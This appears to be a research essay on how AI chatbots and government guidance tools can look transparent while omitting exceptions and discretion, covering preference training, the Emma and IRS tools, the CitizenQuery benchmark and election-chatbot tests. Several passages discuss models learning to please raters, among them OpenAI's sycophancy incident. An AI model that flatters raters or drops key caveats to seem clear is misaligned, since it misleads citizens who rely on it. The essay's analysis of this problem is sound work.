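# Perceived transparency and real disclosure in AI answers to citizens

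## What it means to look transparent and to inform

AI language models answer questions about benefits, taxes, immigration and other dealings with public bodies, both in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and in assistants on agencies' own websites. Developers train these models in part on judgments of answer quality. A rater, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. Researchers call this preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

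A rater can easily see whether an answer is polite, well ordered and easy to follow. It is harder to judge whether the answer leaves the citizen better informed, because that depends on the law and on the practice of the office that handles the case. ("Citizen" here means anyone who asks about their dealings with a public body, whatever their nationality.) If raters favour answers that look open and clear, a model could learn to produce such answers without informing citizens. Scholars of public administration have long studied a similar gap between publishing information and making it understood, and machine-learning researchers have studied what models learn from raters, but few studies combine the two subjects.

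### Access, understanding and impression

Scholars of government usually define transparency by access. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017), in *25 Years of Transparency Research*, reviewed 187 studies from 1990 to 2015 and found two types of definition, one based on how much information is available and the other on who can access it. They combined the two, defining transparency as the extent to which outsiders have access to information about how public organisations work. This definition does not require outsiders to understand the information, so a benefits agency that posted its entire decision manual online would do well by it even if no claimant could understand the manual.

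David Heald, who studies public-sector accounting, distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. He listed the distinction among other dichotomies in his 2006 chapter *Varieties of Transparency* and explained it in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022). Nominal transparency is apparent compliance with the laws and standards on openness while obstacles to understanding keep the information from its audience. Effective transparency requires an audience that can access, understand and use the information. The two may rise together for a while, after which nominal transparency may keep rising as effective transparency falls. Heald calls the gap between them a "transparency illusion".

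Heald's example is the British public accounts. Britain scores highly on international indices of fiscal openness, yet its Treasury strongly wanted to keep public-private partnerships off the government's balance sheet. For more than 25 years it denied that motive and cited value for money instead. In 2018 the civil service's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that keeping liabilities off the balance sheet was the key motivation, contradicting the official line at the time. Heald also gives a general reason to distrust rising scores: organisations under a transparency requirement learn what it takes to comply and get better at reporting in the approved way, a process uncomfortably similar to preference training.

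Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, apply the distinction to AI in public services. In their view, practitioners of AI transparency mostly produce technical descriptions of algorithms, which the public finds hard to understand and cannot act on. They use the term "meaningful transparency" only for transparency that engineers can produce, that connects with a person's own life, and that helps make action possible.

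European law has a similar standard. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. She sought the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, guarantees people in that position. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, in case C-203/22, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied, concise and intelligible enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information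 she had already received, including a score, suggested very good credit, which was at odds with the decision it was supposed to explain. The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, so it does not apply to a chatbot that answers a general question about deadlines. Its test is still instructive because it depends on what the recipient can understand and do with the explanation.

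Perceived transparency is a separate measure of how open, clear and candid a reader or rater judges an answer to be, and it need not match the formal rules on openness. *Does Transparency Reach Citizens?* (2025) compared survey responses from 28 European countries with five indicators of each country's accountability rules and found that the scope of the rules did not predict how transparent people thought their government was. National rules are very different from a single AI answer, so the finding is only a reason not to infer one measure from another. *Transparency is in the eye of the beholder* is more relevant to raters. In its survey data, public employees' ratings of transparency grouped into efficiency, reliability and access, while citizens' ratings grouped into accessibility and utility. Citizens who thought poorly of public employees also gave lower transparency ratings. Two groups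 can therefore rate different things on the same questionnaire, and their ratings can partly reflect their opinion of the people providing the service.

Informativeness is how much an answer improves the reader's knowledge or ability to act. To measure it, researchers need a test with right answers or a decision that can turn out well or badly. Asking readers whether they found an answer informative measures perceived transparency instead, no matter how many readers are asked.

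### A late application

Suppose a public body pays a heating grant. People must apply within 30 days of the date on a letter, but under the rulebook an official may accept a late application if the applicant had "good cause". The official therefore has discretion, meaning they can lawfully decide either way. Staff usually accept a hospital stay or a death in the family as good cause and seldom accept forgetfulness. The rulebook doesn't specify how much proof to ask for, and offices differ. A woman who has just spent three weeks in hospital writes on day 41 to ask whether she can still apply. The model could send her either of two answers.

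Answer A:

> Thanks for getting in touch! Deadlines can be confusing, so here is how it works. Applications for the heating grant must arrive within 30 days of the date on your letter, which you'll find in the top right-hand corner. For full details, see the "When to apply" page.

Answer B:

> The limit is 30 days, but an official may accept a late application if you had "good cause". A hospital stay or a bereavement usually counts, but forgetting usually doesn't. I suggest sending the form now with a short explanation and any proof you have, such as a discharge letter. Offices differ in how much proof they want, so acceptance isn't certain.

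For citizens, disclosure means telling them the rule that applies, the discretion an official has, and the uncertainty that remains. Answer B discloses all three. Answer A accurately gives only the general rule. It resembles the official guidance that legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call "simplexity", which explains complex law simply without changing the law or pointing out its complexity.

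The woman who reads B can post the form that afternoon with her discharge letter, knowing that it may be refused. The woman who reads A sees that she is eleven days late and most likely gives up. She may even know less than before. If she had thought there was a one in two chance that the office would consider a late application, and A lowered her estimate to one in ten, then A made her less accurate on the point she asked about. A test with the question "Can an official accept an application after day 30?" would detect this, but a rating scale for clarity probably would not.

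A also harms some readers more than others. Someone who forgot the deadline loses little by giving up, since an official would probably have refused, but the hospital patient loses a grant she had a good chance of getting. An average over all readers would understate the harm to the people for whom the exception exists.

A rater comparing the two answers without a rulebook can open the page A links to and confirm the 30 days. B has no link, its central claim is harder to check, and "offices differ" could look like evasion. Nothing in A shows that an exception is missing, and only someone who knows about the exception would look for it. Choosing A would therefore be reasonable on the evidence the rater has. Raters' partial view of what they judge also has consequences for training, which need separate treatment.

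Raters could also reasonably prefer B, and many might, because it is more specific and offers the woman a way forward. Experiments are needed to find out which answer raters actually favour. The example also does not show that frank-sounding answers are the safe choice, since disclosure has to be accurate and a candid tone is as easy to imitate as a tidy layout. If the rulebook made the 30-day limit absolute, B would be a confident invention, and the woman would waste an application by relying on it. A rater without the rulebook could not tell this false B from the true one.

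### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) gives a reason why a reader might stop at answer A. People have limited time and attention and can rarely get to the bottom of a practical question, so they need some rough sign that they have thought about it enough. Nguyen supposes that the feeling of clarity is one such sign, so that people keep looking while they are confused and move on once the matter seems clear.

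Nguyen, drawing on the philosophy of science, describes understanding as grasping how a thing's parts connect, well enough to make predictions and sort new cases. The feeling of clarity usually comes with this grasp, but it can also occur without it, and people can then stop inquiring before they find the flaw. A reader of answer A feels no gap and so has no reason to ring the office. The last sentence of answer B leaves the reader slightly uncomfortable, which in this case is the right prompt to ring.

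Part of the support comes from research on fluency, the ease with which people process information. People more readily believe a statement if it is in a legible font or if they have met the idea before. This is often sensible. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis that ease is a good guide to truth wherever true statements outnumber false ones. Answer A meets that condition, since everything in it about the grant is true, but this does not stop the reader from wrongly treating the matter as closed.

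Nguyen presents the supposition as a plausible hypothesis and calls for more empirical work. His two main cases, conspiracy theories and the numerical value systems of bureaucracies, are also quite different from a question about a grant. He discusses a rival view from the philosopher J. D. Trout, who thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by its predictions. Nguyen grants that this may suit science, where a community can go on testing for generations, but thinks it is too demanding for a person making an everyday decision. The woman with the late form is making that kind of decision, and a rater with a queue of answers to get through probably is too.

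Much of Nguyen's article imagines a manipulator who fakes clarity on purpose, but the argument doesn't require one. For example, a superb pastry shop is a hostile environment for somebody trying to eat well, even though the baker means no harm. In a footnote, Nguyen draws on A. W. Eaton's evolutionary account of artefacts, in which a feature's effect is part of the artefact's function if the feature survives from one version to the next because of that effect, whatever the designer intended. Nguyen has bureaucratic metrics in mind, but the idea fits preference training rather better, since that procedure exists to reproduce whatever features raters choose.

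People are also slow to notice errors of this kind. Nguyen points out that a theory of bridge-building is shown to be bad when the bridges fall down, while other subjects have no such obvious check. A citizen who never applies gets no grant, as answer A led her to expect, so the outcome doesn't expose the error.

### How preference training works

To begin training, the developer collects two answers to the same question, has a rater choose one, and stores the question with the chosen and rejected answers. The rater may be an ordinary annotator, an expert, another AI model or an automatic checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that this choice determines which distinctions the model can learn in the next stage. If raters cannot tell whether an official has discretion, for example, the data will not reflect the difference.

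The developer then fits a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns a single number for each answer instead of text. Call that number r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

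If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. If 70 out of 100 raters choose answer A in the heating-grant case, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. To fit the whole dataset, the developer adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it gives to the raters' choices, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

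The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and if both answers in a pair leave out the good-cause exception, the comparison gives no information about the omission. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The score reflects whatever criteria the raters applied to the answers they saw, so if warmth and a working link decided their choices, r largely measures warmth and links. The formula also assumes that preferences form a single ranking. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

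In the last stage the developer trains the answering model to raise r. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, goes from the pairs to the answering model without a separate reward model.

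The smaller β is, the less often the trained model gives the answer that a minority of raters preferred. The mathematical optimum multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model can write only A or B and begins by writing each half the time. With the gap of 0.85 and β = 1, it ends up writing A 70% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With β = 0.25, it writes A about 97% of the time, so B, the answer that includes the exception, would reach only about 3% of citizens, although 30% of raters preferred it. Real training only approximates this optimum, and real models choose among far more than two answers, but lowering β still tends to make minority answers rarer.

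Developers seldom rely on one reward. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that it first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or by other models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources, whose relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. These signals include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about a faulty update that year, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. For the heating grant, a user would give a thumbs-up minutes after the answer, weeks before any official had looked at a form. A developer could add a signal that rewards a correct account of the good-cause rule, but the person or system computing it would need the rulebook that the rater lacked.

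## Government guidance tools in use

Government agencies were answering citizens' questions automatically long before they could use language models. By June 2020, nearly three quarters of US states had chatbots for the public, many of them built in days, and some federal tools were years older. In the federal tools, officials wrote or approved each answer in advance and the software only selected one. These tools were not trained on raters' judgments of which answer was better, so if their answers still leave out exceptions and discretion, the pressure to simplify must be older than preference training.

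In *Automated Agencies* (2023), Blank and Osofsky looked at how well such answers match the law. They began the work for a 2019 conference on tax law and AI, and expanded it in 2021 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. The research eventually ran for five years and covered every federal agency, according to *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2025), a chapter of their later book. They put questions to the two most developed tools and compared the answers with statutes, regulations and court decisions. In autumn 2021 they held ten interviews with officials who ran or supported such tools.

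Blank and Osofsky chose not to interview users, because agencies already surveyed them and because they wanted to study how the law changes when a tool turns it into an answer, which users could not report. Their method can therefore show a gap between an answer and the law, but not what a reader understood. It also can't yield an error rate, because they did not draw their questions at random. They describe their cases as examples and expect that others could find many more.

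Researchers found that government guidance tools produced "simplexity", a simple account of law that remains complex. Simplicity, by contrast, would mean repealing the complicated provision. The tools sometimes presented unsettled law as settled, added the agency's own interpretation, or left out exceptions and requirements.

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 gives American agencies a legal reason to write this way. It requires their public communications to be clear, concise and well organised, qualities that a reader can judge without knowing the law. Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, another chapter of the book, trace the problem to Congress writing complicated law, often with ambiguities and mistakes, which agencies then have to explain in simple terms. In their view, automation makes this worse because people expect an online tool to be simpler and easier to apply than a printed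 publication.

### Emma and the long trip abroad

US Citizenship and Immigration Services launched a virtual assistant in December 2015 called Emma, after Emma Lazarus, whose poem is on the base of the Statue of Liberty. Users type a question in their own words, in English or Spanish. The software identifies the topic, displays a prepared answer and usually opens a page of the agency's website underneath.

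Some of Emma's simplifications did little harm. One answer said the purpose of fiancé visas was to speed up the immigration process. A federal appeals court had described their purpose as letting people enter the country temporarily while they wait for permanent visas, which can take months or years. The visa reunites couples sooner but doesn't speed up the whole process. Blank and Osofsky doubt that the simplification would mislead anybody in a way that matters, and they accept that a fuller explanation might have distracted couples from what they most wanted to know.

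The next example is more serious. A permanent resident has a sick relative in another country who needs care for up to eight months. She doesn't want to endanger her immigration status, so she asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for that long. According to the answer, permanent residents are free to travel, and a trip of less than a year usually does not affect their status, although they can lose it if they did not intend to make the United States their permanent home. The rest of the answer covers the passport and green card she will need to travel.

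All of this is accurate about permanent residence. But many permanent residents expect to become citizens, which generally requires five years of continuous residence. Under the regulations, an absence of six months to a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can satisfy the immigration service that it did not. The trip could therefore delay her citizenship, and with it the right to vote, a US passport and security against deportation, but Emma's answer contained no warning of this.

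The agency did publish the warning, and Blank and Osofsky traced the route to it. The woman would have to notice a link about "physical presence requirements" for naturalisation and guess that it related to her trip. Clicking it produced a long second answer about a different requirement, with one sentence mentioning a separate rule on continuous residence. The warning that an absence of more than six months may be a problem was on the web page that opened beneath that answer, not in the answer itself. It also appeared under a tab about trips longer than one year, which someone planning an eight-month trip has little reason to open. In Heald's terms, the agency was nominally transparent because the rule was on its website. Nobody measured how many people would get that far, so it is unknown whether the agency was effectively transparent.

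Blank and Osofsky think the error occurred when the software sorted the question. It filed the question under permanent residence, and the prepared answer covered only that topic. A lawyer would probably have considered what else an eight-month absence could affect.

Emma also handled questions involving discretion poorly. Blank and Osofsky adapted a case from a news report about permanent residents stranded abroad during the pandemic. In their version, a woman with a weakened immune system left to quarantine in Canada and stayed for over a year. Now vaccinated, she wants to come home and asks whether a permanent resident can leave the United States for more than a year. Emma gave the same reply as before. She would reasonably conclude that her trip was not safe, because the reply described only trips of under a year as usually safe. The page underneath advised people planning a longer absence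 to apply for a re-entry permit before leaving, but she had already left.

Neither text mentioned that a border officer might let her in. Aaron Bowker, a spokesman for US Customs and Border Protection, had told a reporter that officers decide such cases one by one and consider, for example, whether airlines had stopped flying. A woman who read only Emma's answer might never go to the border. Much like the heating-grant applicant on day 41, she has missed a limit and an official can excuse her, but the answer mentions only the limit.

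There was a good reason for caution here. Bowker also said it was hard to tell everybody that things would be all right. Blank and Osofsky agree that an answer encouraging people to count on an officer's goodwill could raise false hopes or tempt them into risky decisions. They compare Emma with a lawyer, who might give the general rule, add that officers can make exceptions, and explain what officers tend to consider. Such advice would meet the definition of disclosure used here without promising an outcome. How much the woman lost by not getting it depends on how often officers readmitted people like her, which the study does not report.

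### Definite answers to unsettled questions

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, first built its tool for its own telephone staff. Callers had been getting inconsistent and sometimes conflicting answers from staff who looked things up in printed publications. In 2008 the agency gave staff a program that supplied questions to ask and then an answer to read out. It released a version for taxpayers, the Interactive Tax Assistant, in 2010. A user picks a topic and works through fixed questions to reach a screen headed "Answers". The tool covered 55 topics in January 2021. It had over five million visits in 2020, about twice as many as in a normal year.

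The tool handles simple questions well. A single mother who asked about her filing deadline in April 2020 would have answered a few questions about where she lived and whether she was due a refund, then learned that the deadline had moved to 15 July because of the pandemic.

Whether the cost of a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree is tax deductible is a harder question. In Blank and Osofsky's example, a car salesperson is considering the degree so he can move into management at his dealership. One of the tool's questions is whether he needs the course to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or business. He answers no because the dealership doesn't officially require managers to have an MBA. After a few more questions, the tool displays a message that the expense is deductible.

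He may be right to deduct it. The US Tax Court allowed such deductions in cases from 1977 and 2005 and refused them in cases from 1983 and 1988. The answer can depend on details of a person's work and motives, which the tool's yes-or-no questions did not cover. If he claims the deduction and the IRS audits him, the tool's answer does not bind the agency and may not protect him from a penalty. Taxpayers can defend themselves against some penalties by showing a "reasonable basis" for a claim, but the regulations list the sources that count, and the Interactive Tax Assistant is not among them. An opening notice said that the answers were not "written advice", but not that users could not hold the IRS to them.

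Other answers cost taxpayers money. A student wins a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and appear at fundraising events. Her parents use the tool to find out whether the scholarship is taxable. One question is how much of it was payment for services she had to perform, and they reasonably choose "All". The tool then classifies the scholarship as taxable, without any question about whether the university would cancel it if she couldn't take part, for instance because of injury. The IRS ruled in 1977 that an athletic scholarship is not taxable as long as the university won't cancel it in that situation.

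Some of the mistakes would save the government money and others would cost it money, so a wish to save money can't explain all of them. The MBA and scholarship answers are both definite, but the law depends on facts the tool didn't collect.

However, the two kinds of mistake are not equally likely to be discovered. An auditor may contact the salesperson who claims too much, but nobody is likely to tell the swimmer's parents that they paid tax unnecessarily, or the woman in Canada that an officer would have let her in. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore hear least about answers that wrongly discouraged people. Blank and Osofsky add that richer people can pay a lawyer to check the underlying law, so the losses fall mostly on people who consult only the tool.

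### Measuring success without checking the law

By 2020, the immigration service reported that Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries from over 11 million users. It put the tool's "success rate" at 93% in English and 90% in Spanish, and said that "I don't know" replies had become much rarer.

In interviews, officials said they checked whether the software had matched a question to the answer the user would have wanted. They also tracked how often it found no answer, added material to reduce these failures, and surveyed users about whether the tool was easy to use and gave them what they were looking for. Emma's answer about the eight-month trip could have passed all these checks, since it was on the topic the software had identified, it was not an "I don't know", and the woman would probably have left satisfied. Blank and Osofsky found little evaluation of any other kind, and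 nothing designed to catch an accurate description of the law that would mislead someone in unusual circumstances.

Fewer "I don't know" replies mean a better service if the agency has added information people need. But the number also falls if the software gives loosely related answers where it used to reply "I don't know." A success rate that counts both changes as progress is a poor measure of how well the service informs people.

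One official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because lawyers and specialists had approved all of it, and that at worst the tool would show a user the wrong item. This confidence has some basis, since checking the text is a serious safeguard and Emma's statement about residence status was correct. But the lawyers approved each text without knowing the plans of the person who would read it, and whether the text is enough for that person depends on those plans.

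Some officials also believed that people did not rely on the tools, because the tools gave general information and anyone taking a legal position would still have to fill in a form. That overlooks people who read the answer and decide not to fill in a form. It is also hard to reconcile with the effort agencies put into promoting the tools. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the answers' personal style, with its use of "you" and "your", encourages reliance. The research they cite comes from marketing, so this is only a reasonable guess about tax guidance.

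The immigration service had one measure based on what people did, which was the number of calls they made. When it launched Emma, its call centres were getting more than a million calls a month, and it hoped the tool would relieve them. Calls did not fall substantially. People may have rung because Emma had not settled their question, or Emma may have attracted people who would never have rung. The agency concluded that it had mainly created another route to the same information. Emma had a 93% success rate but had not freed many staff for harder questions, which was one of the reasons for building it.

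### The case for short answers

The officials had evidence for keeping answers brief. In usability tests, users asked questions that the answer they had just read already covered. Others complained that the amount of text got in the way of solving their problem. "People don't read and they don't want a lot of content," one official said, and the agency responded with very short answers and links to the details. Another official said that government guidance in general goes through a cycle in which one administration adds disclosures, people stop reading because there are so many, and the next administration removes them.

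This is a good argument against putting all the requirements in a chat window, because a warning is useless if nobody reads it. It is a weaker argument for the particular omissions Blank and Osofsky found. Emma's answer had room to remind travellers that they need a passport, so it could also have included a ten-word warning such as "A trip of more than six months can delay citizenship." The tests showed that people skip long answers, but not that they would skip one short sentence about a serious risk. An agency could test that quite cheaply.

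Officials also defend the tools by pointing to the alternatives. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received, and callers who got through had waited twenty minutes on average. The agency's printed guides can run to hundreds of pages. Prepared answers also treat everyone alike, and the IRS built its tool because staff had been contradicting one another. Blank and Osofsky accept all this. They don't consider automated guidance uniquely bad, and they point out that a much simpler legal system would be worse at directing benefits to the right people. They compare the tools with a lawyer, which is a demanding standard because most users don't have one. Emma might compare fairly well with a phone call that nobody answers, but the study did not test this.

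To keep the benefits, they recommend that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or contradicts a tool's answer, date the answers, and keep a public archive of changes. They also recommend that agencies publish the full set of questions and branches behind a tool like the tax assistant and have independent experts evaluate the user's experience. In June 2022 the Administrative Conference adopted twenty recommendations based on this work. Most of the twenty would add little to what a user has to read, so the finding that people skip long answers is only a weak objection to them.

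### Language models and British government questions

A language model writes a new reply to each question instead of using a prepared answer. It could, in principle, add the warning about citizenship for a woman planning an eight-month trip. It can also get the rules wrong, and no lawyer will have had the chance to correct the reply before she reads it.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a test of how well language models answer citizens' questions in Britain. It was published while the UK government was considering its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. The test contains 22,066 questions with reference answers, drawn from 2,781 pages of the government website gov.uk. Most of the questions ask how to do something, such as apply for a benefit. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote the questions and answers. The researchers had it imitate the way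 people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit, and gave each question an imagined asker with an age, income, education and region. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice.

The researchers tested eleven models on part of this collection. Seven of the models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. A small classifier first removed any reply in which the model had declined to answer. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each remaining answer into separate claims and checked every claim against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines two fractions:

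precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect answer scores 1. The researchers tested each model twice, once with a basic instruction and once after showing it three sample questions with answers. In the average results below, "extra claims" is the number of claims in the model's answer minus the number of facts in the reference.

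| Model | Score, no samples | Score, three samples | Extra claims, no samples | Extra claims, three samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.863 | 16.63 | 15.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.840 | 6.68 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.797 | 8.39 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.860 | 6.62 | 7.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.803 | 5.40 | 4.77 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 14.17 | 12.48 |
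| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 14.01 | 15.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.754 | 11.78 | 10.24 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.800 | 7.50 | 7.66 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.797 | 8.45 | 8.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.799 | 5.69 | 7.54 |

The average scores hide a lot of variation. Without samples, ChatGPT o3 had a median score of 0.96, so at least half its answers were close to perfect, but its mean was only 0.81 because a minority scored very badly. Every other model showed the same pattern to some degree. This is awkward for citizens, who see only one answer.

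The models also hardly ever declined to answer. Without samples, the highest refusal rate was 1.37%, for Kimi K2, and most of the others were so low that classifier errors could explain them. Majithia and colleagues conclude that models used for public services need to acknowledge that they can be wrong.

The Open Data Institute, the London research body behind much of the work, published some of the errors. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, and following it would put the parent to needless expense. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. The same model's answer to a small charity gave the ordinary deadline for self-assessment tax returns, with no question about the charity's legal form, although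 both the return and its due date depend on it. Blank and Osofsky would have recognised this last error, but an official who had to approve the text in advance would probably have caught the other two.

### What the benchmark counts as a good answer

High scores on this test are weaker evidence of disclosure than they look. The reference answers come from gov.uk, so a model's score doesn't fall when it omits an exception that the website also omits. Its score may fall if it mentions the exception, because the checker will find no support for it. The researchers also adjusted their instructions to keep unnecessary referrals to other authorities out of the reference answers. This was sensible because "ask the office" is no use for checking facts, but it can be the best advice when an official has discretion.

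The formula can give a full score to an answer that omits relevant facts. Suppose the reference answer for the heating grant contains four facts: people must apply within 30 days, the 30 days run from the date on the letter, an official may accept a late application for good cause, and offices differ in the proof they ask for. A model's answer makes four claims, all about the deadline: the limit is 30 days, the period starts on the date of the letter, an application on day 31 is late, and one on day 41 is late too. The reference supports all four, so precision is 4/4. Recall is also 4/4, because the formula counts supported claims regardless of how many different facts they cover. The score is therefore 1, even though the answer doesn't mention good cause.

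Answer B told the woman about the exception. If the checker splits it into six claims, three match the reference: the limit, the exception and the differences between offices. The other three, on hospital stays, forgetfulness and sending proof with the form, go beyond it. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/4 and the score is 0.6. These numbers are invented, and answer B would score higher against a fuller reference. In real answers, models that cover more of the reference may well tend to score higher. Still, the example shows that an answer can score high and leave out the one fact a citizen needs.

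Repetition may have raised some of the real scores as well. Claude 4.5 Haiku's median was 0.92, which requires at least 86% of the claims in an answer to have support. Its answers contained on average almost 17 more claims than the reference had facts. If the reference had ten facts and the answer had 27 claims, those ten facts would have to support about 23 of the claims. Majithia and colleagues noticed repeated material in Claude's long answers, along with tables and loosely related information. A lenient checker would also raise scores, although they compared a sample of the checker's verdicts with human judgments and found close agreement.

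A candid answer might also be excluded before scoring, because the classifier's categories for declining to answer include replies that set out two opposing views or express uncertainty. "Courts have decided this both ways" would be an accurate reply to the MBA question, and it could fall into either category. This probably happened rarely, since the researchers required high confidence from the classifier and did not count ordinary disclaimers. Questions based on gov.uk's practical guidance may also rarely call for such a reply.

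The researchers only showed the models three sample answers, though the Open Data Institute described them as forcing models to be more concise and drew particular attention to what happened when answers got shorter. Six of the eleven models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045. The sixth, ChatGPT 5.2, scored slightly higher. Four of the five models that made more claims also scored higher. For the ChatGPT models, the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, because each model was tested on only 500 questions and the scores varied widely.

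The institute interprets the results to mean that models asked for a concentrated answer do not put gov.uk's information first. The models may instead have cut accurate material along with the padding, which would lower recall. The results do not show what would happen if someone simply told a model to be brief, but they are a reason to recheck accuracy after shortening a chatbot's answers, as the US agencies did in response to user feedback.

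Developers have released stronger models since February 2026, and the benchmark tested models without web search, which many people's chatbots now have. The scores will therefore become outdated sooner than the problems with the scoring. Unlike Emma, these models come from developers who commonly use preference training, but the benchmark tests only finished models, so it can't show whether that training caused the errors. A missing exception could come from the website, the model's other training, its instructions or the preference data. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to vary it and hold the rest constant.

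### Questions from voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on questions about voting. Voting rules vary by state and often by county, but these questions usually have a definite answer at any given time. Testers can therefore identify errors more easily than they could in answers about decisions left to a border officer's discretion.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest of the tests described here. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search features. The questions covered 63 competitive races. The testers chose the questions using Google Autocomplete data, which reflects what people commonly type, so the results are more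 likely to reflect ordinary use than those from a lawyer's hypothetical cases. They found inaccurate and outdated information about both voting and candidates. Accuracy differed substantially between services, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish.

The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. Citations make an answer look open to inspection, and a patient voter can use them to check it, but they don't make the source reliable. On 20 October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that the firm had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators, including the one run by The New York Times, had also included its numbers, so even a voter who checked them might have found them confirmed.

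Other groups looked for missing information as well as mistakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, made completeness part of its accuracy measure. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models with 400 prompts each across ten states. States United's *AI and Elections* (August 2026) found that chatbots did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Leaving out this link matters more for voting than for many subjects, because rules can change between elections and voters can confirm the current ones on the official site.

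Michael Pomante, a researcher at States United, said that the services often relied on crowdsourced websites and gave incomplete answers, even as their factual accuracy improved. He added that such gaps could affect whether voters feel prepared to vote. A clear answer that omits a requirement may also leave a voter feeling prepared until a poll worker asks for a document the answer didn't mention. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to test readers as well as answers, as the Behavioural Insights Team did in a chatbot trial.

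## Survey experiments on transparency and trust in government

Most experiments on how people respond to government information have measured trust rather than knowledge. Governments have long hoped that openness would increase citizens' trust, and public administration researchers test this by showing people a text and asking what they think of the public body it describes. Developers collect ratings of AI answers in a similar way, from readers who look briefly at a text and report their impression.

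In the standard design, researchers randomly assign each participant to a text. A control group reads only general information about the public body. The other groups also read about a decision, a policy or its results, in more or less detail. All participants then rate the body's competence, benevolence (whether it cares about the public's welfare) and honesty. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinions, so a clear difference in their ratings must come from the texts.

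Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, ran a survey experiment with 1,546 Dutch adults on three regulators of financial markets, schools and health care. The control groups read a short description of the regulator. The other groups also read that it had caught an organisation breaking the rules, had given it a second chance and had later punished it. Some of these groups learned how the regulator had reached the final decision, some why, some both and some neither.

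Reading about the decisions raised trust in the school and health regulators but had no clear effect for the financial one. The texts accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Texts about procedure and texts about reasons had similar effects, except that reasons raised trust in the school regulator more than the other texts did. The control groups read about no decision, so part of the rise could reflect approval of a regulator that had acted firmly. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because trust in the school regulator rose even though participants agreed least with its sanction.

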